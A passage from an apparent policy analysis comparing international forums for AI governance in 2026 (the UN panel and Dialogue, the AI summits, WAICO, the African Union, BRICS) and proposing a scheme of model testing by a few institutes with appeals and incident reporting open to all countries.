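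Supporters wanted different things from the panel. China asked it to treat help for developing countries as a core issue, while the European Union stressed scientific independence. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert's links with state institutions, including a bank. Britain asked the members to publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements. In July, five researchers argued in Tech Policy Press that the panel had not established its independence with its first report.

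In that preliminary report, the panel warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act. It estimated that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. Tanner and colleagues write that the co-chairs left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

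The panel gives governments that have no testing institute an assessment that no AI company wrote. However, it analyses existing research and does not test models. It depends on what developers and outside researchers choose to publish, so it cannot make up for what companies leave out of their Hiroshima reports.

### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance higher, at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also took part, although Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that the organisers vetted delegates in advance.

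The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the session after six months of consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. The G7 had given outsiders far less time to comment on the Hiroshima code. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

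Governments also disagreed about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them in their statements, but the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The split was not strictly between rich and poor countries, since Japan is a G7 member and Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in the February debate. EJIL: Talk! found more agreement among governments on access to AI technology and on their ability to set conditions for its use.

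The UN could get commitments on access, but it did not get any in Geneva. Guterres proposed a child safety pledge, guaranteed access for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. The session produced a summary in which the co-chairs recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. Like the chair's statement from the G7 digital ministers in October, it describes a discussion and commits nobody to anything. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

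Frontier developers have a more regular place in a separate UN body. The AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July 2026 by the UN's telecommunications agency and others, has about 44 members, including leaders from Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo and executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The commission gives a few African leaders repeated contact with the companies, which no African leader got from a single lunch at Evian. But its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, not testing frontier models.

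### The November vote

Agreement at the UN became harder in late November, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions and objections from the United States and the EU, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports 42 abstentions.

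The draft is less radical than the vote might suggest. It supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to RAPSI (2026), a Russian legal news agency. It also calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life and does not cover military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat, said its supporters wanted a digital future free from the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations.

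EU governments had voted for the panel in February, so in November they were probably objecting to the draft's sponsor or wording rather than to a UN role in AI. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Even if it passes, a project that began by consensus will have become, within 16 months, another dispute between Russia and the West.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Each AI summit has a host that chooses the guests and leads the drafting, much as a G7 presidency does, but summit hosts have invited many more countries, including China. The table shows how support for the main text changed from one summit to the next. The counts exclude the European Union.

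| Summit | Countries supporting the text | United States | China | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 at first | No | Yes | Public benefit, jobs and access |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | Adoption and development |

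The summits' subject changed as attendance grew. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described a move from safety to "action" and then to "impact". Kratsios, who led the American delegation, approved of the change but suspected it was mostly cosmetic.

The arrival of more developing countries probably contributed to the shift away from safety, since their governments tend to care most about getting and using AI. But the United States had at least as much to do with it. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance had urged governments to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

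In the New Delhi declaration, governments backed several voluntary projects, including a charter on spreading access to AI, but placed no duties on developers. At the same summit, leading AI companies promised to share anonymised findings on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages and cultures. The testing promise matters to countries outside the G7 because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Yoruba or Khmer.

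Kratsios told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported before the New Delhi declaration was released. Shortly after his remark, the United States supported the declaration. The two positions are compatible because the declaration gave no international body any power.

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Japan also wants to host one but gave no date when its prime minister raised the idea at Evian.

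### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and the first 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Eight more signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November.

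WAICO's lists of signatories include 13 African countries, though participants in a discussion at Brookings thought it had attracted few. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counted ten African founders, and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo joined them. WAICO therefore has at least as many African countries as the much larger Hiroshima Friends Group had in August 2026. Kenya, one of the founders, had been a guest at Evian a month before WAICO's founding.

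The legal scholar Magliveras (2026) explains how the organisation is meant to work. Any state can apply to join, and the agreement sets no political conditions. Every member sits on the council, where China would have no veto. The council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two thirds of the members must attend. If all 38 founders joined, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 votes would pass a decision.

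A small country would therefore have a vote in WAICO that it does not have as a Hiroshima Friend. China could still have more influence than the voting rules give it, because it wrote the proposal, hosts the headquarters and can offer money, staff and technology that most members lack. The council sets members' yearly contributions and may accept donations from companies, individuals and other governments.

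WAICO's planned work includes training, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and coordinating members' rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI. None of the functions Magliveras lists would require developers to test a model or delay its release. Western companies are not involved, and Chinese developers would answer to the Chinese government whether or not the organisation existed.

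The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature approved it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. Three days later the ministry still described the organisation as yet to be set up. Magliveras worries that the organisation could start with only three members, two of which would make a quorum, and end up as little more than a bilateral arrangement.

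Participants at Brookings called WAICO more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments. That was a fair description in late 2026, but the organisation has not begun work, so it is early to judge it. The participants also pointed out that China has so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

### The African Union and BRICS

In its 2024 continental strategy, the African Union treats AI mainly as a tool for development in fields such as farming, health and education. It asks its members to write national strategies, invest in data and computing, and protect people from harm, with work planned in phases up to 2030. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund for the continent. The fund was only proposed, but its size suggests how much money they think they need.

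BRICS leaders adopted their own statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted the UN at the centre of global rules, respect for each country's sovereignty, and fair access to technology, including open-source models. BRICS has no more power to bind companies than the G7 has. Its members include China, home to several leading developers, but the leaders asked for access and influence rather than limits on what those developers may release.

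African and BRICS governments therefore agree on much. Magliveras cites a suggestion that WAICO grew out of the BRICS statement. But BRICS members pursue their aims through different forums. Brazil, Russia and South Africa signed China's agreement, while India held its own summit and asked the G7 for access to American models.

### What Washington objects to

The Trump administration's main objection is to central control. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI cannot lead to a better future under international bureaucracies, and that rules made in the name of safety could become instruments of tyranny. The current UN bodies do not justify these fears. The panel gives no policy advice, the Dialogue has no power to regulate, and Magliveras sees no prospect of binding rules from either. A more reasonable worry is that voluntary texts can become binding over time. Banking rules did, but they came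 from a small club of central banks, not the UN.

American officials also say the subject is outside the UN's remit. In February their representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Spain's representative answered that AI creates "an interdependence that demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Kratsios gave that answer some support in New Delhi when he said that more than three quarters of the billion people who use leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. If governance must be local, as Kratsios also argued, those users' governments need some way to influence the choices developers make in California.

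A third objection is that rivals would shape any global standard. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) describes the administration's particular concern about Russia and China. The objection has some merit, since Russia wrote the draft put to a vote in November. But a country that stays away makes it easier for its rivals to write the next one. Participants at Brookings agreed that American involvement would improve any forum's chances of progress.

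Kratsios argued more convincingly that rules built around speculative risks protect established companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. Complex certification does favour large companies, and governments did put capacity first in the UN consultations. But governments that want help can also want rules. In February the Group of 77 and China asked for "comprehensive international frameworks that guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries".

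The United States instead offers those countries help directly. Kratsios announced AI lending and aid programmes at several American agencies, support for partners' own AI companies, and a Tech Prosperity Corps that would send technical volunteers abroad. Such help could be more useful to a health ministry than another declaration. Kratsios also promised partners independent infrastructure built by American companies: "They build it; it's yours." Four months later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut out every foreigner. A government that owns a data centre can still lose access to the best model it was running through an American company, so the offer reduces dependence but doesn't end it.

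There is some room for agreement. In June 2026 a State Department official told Nextgov that the United States saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms". Sharing information about incidents would fit that description much better than a global licence for models.

### Does wider membership weaken the result?

Supporters of small groups often argue that every additional country weakens a text. The table lists one concrete commitment from each forum beside the Hiroshima code.

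| Forum | Commitment | Who has to act | Compared with the Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Publish a scientific assessment every year | 40 experts | More independent of companies, but asks nothing of them |
| UN Dialogue | Meet again in May 2027 | Governments | Much weaker |
| AI summits | Seoul, 2024: set risk thresholds and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them | 16 companies | More specific |
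| WAICO | Pay yearly contributions | Member states, once the agreement is in force | Legally binding, but not about safety |
| African Union | Carry out a continental strategy by 2030 | African governments | More about using AI than about building it |
| BRICS | Support a central role for the UN | Member governments | No duties for developers |

The UN Dialogue fits the argument well. More than 160 countries took part, but they could not even agree on whether to mention human rights, and the Dialogue ended without a negotiated text. However, the General Assembly had designed it for discussion, so it was always unlikely to produce a code of conduct.

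The Seoul commitments are the best evidence that a wider forum can produce more demanding promises. The 16 companies that signed them agreed to decide in advance which risks would make them stop, although each company sets its own thresholds. The Hiroshima code covers identifying and reducing risks but does not include this step. The Seoul signatories included Meta and xAI, which have never filed a Hiroshima report, and Zhipu AI from China.

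The British and South Korean governments, though, were the ones that obtained the promise from the companies. The other delegations at Seoul did not have to approve each line, so the promise should not be credited to all the countries there.

Small groups can also produce weak texts, such as the Kananaskis statement on AI. The US government's attitude probably explains the strength of a text better than the number of countries does. The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments both predate the Trump administration that took office in 2025, and the texts the United States joined afterwards demanded less of developers. When France went ahead with the Paris Call without the United States, developers again accepted some duties.

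Including more developing countries seems to shift governments' discussions toward access, skills and money. These are the main issues for a country without a single large computing cluster, though someone who cares only about catastrophic risk may see the shift as a loss of substance.

### Testing by a few, with reporting to all

A small group could handle the work that needs secrecy and expertise, while every country kept some way to see and challenge the results. Participants at Brookings discussed parts of this design. They suggested separating what developers should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators, and wanted independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes. One thought the UN could coordinate existing bodies instead of making new rules.

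In a full version, the American, British and Japanese institutes might test a new model and find that it can break into widely used banking software. They would share the details only with the developer and the companies that can repair the flaws. Bank regulators in every country, including Peru, would receive a warning and a deadline for installing the repair. The institutes would publish the test method and the score once it was safe to do so.

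Any government could then appeal. Kenya, for example, might object that the testers had tried to get around the model's safeguards only in English. The testers would have to repeat the test in Swahili or explain publicly why they would not.

Civil aviation, which Modi mentioned at Evian, already combines a small group with a universal one. The International Civil Aviation Organization has 193 member states, but an elected council of 36 adopts its technical standards by a two-thirds vote. A new standard takes effect unless a majority of all members disapprove within a set period of at least three months. A country that cannot comply must tell the others how its practice differs. The United States is a member and has long accepted these rules.

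AI would be harder to govern this way. Governments agreed the aviation treaty in 1944, when each could already refuse to let a foreign aircraft land, but people can download a model without a government's permission. Three months is also a long time in AI, roughly the lead that the best closed models had over the best open one in December 2026. Appeals would therefore work better after a release than before it, and a successful appeal would change the next round of tests. This would also avoid giving 193 governments the power to block an American product, which Washington would refuse to accept.

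The testing institutes could not credibly hear the appeals, because they would be judging complaints about themselves. The UN panel has the expertise and a broad membership, but its co-chairs have avoided giving policy advice to protect its reputation for neutrality. Ruling on disputes between governments could damage that reputation more than advice would. A few independent experts, chosen jointly by the institutes and the General Assembly, might be more acceptable to both sides.

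Incident reporting would be the easiest part to start with, because the United States has already expressed interest in coordinating on real harms. It could also cover events that never appear in a model's public documents. One participant at Brookings raised a breach of internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during OpenAI's testing of unreleased models. New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident without sharing a regulator, and countries could do the same. Poorer governments would also need money for staff who can read the reports and act on them, so the UN's work on capacity and the G7's work on testing would have to be coordinated.
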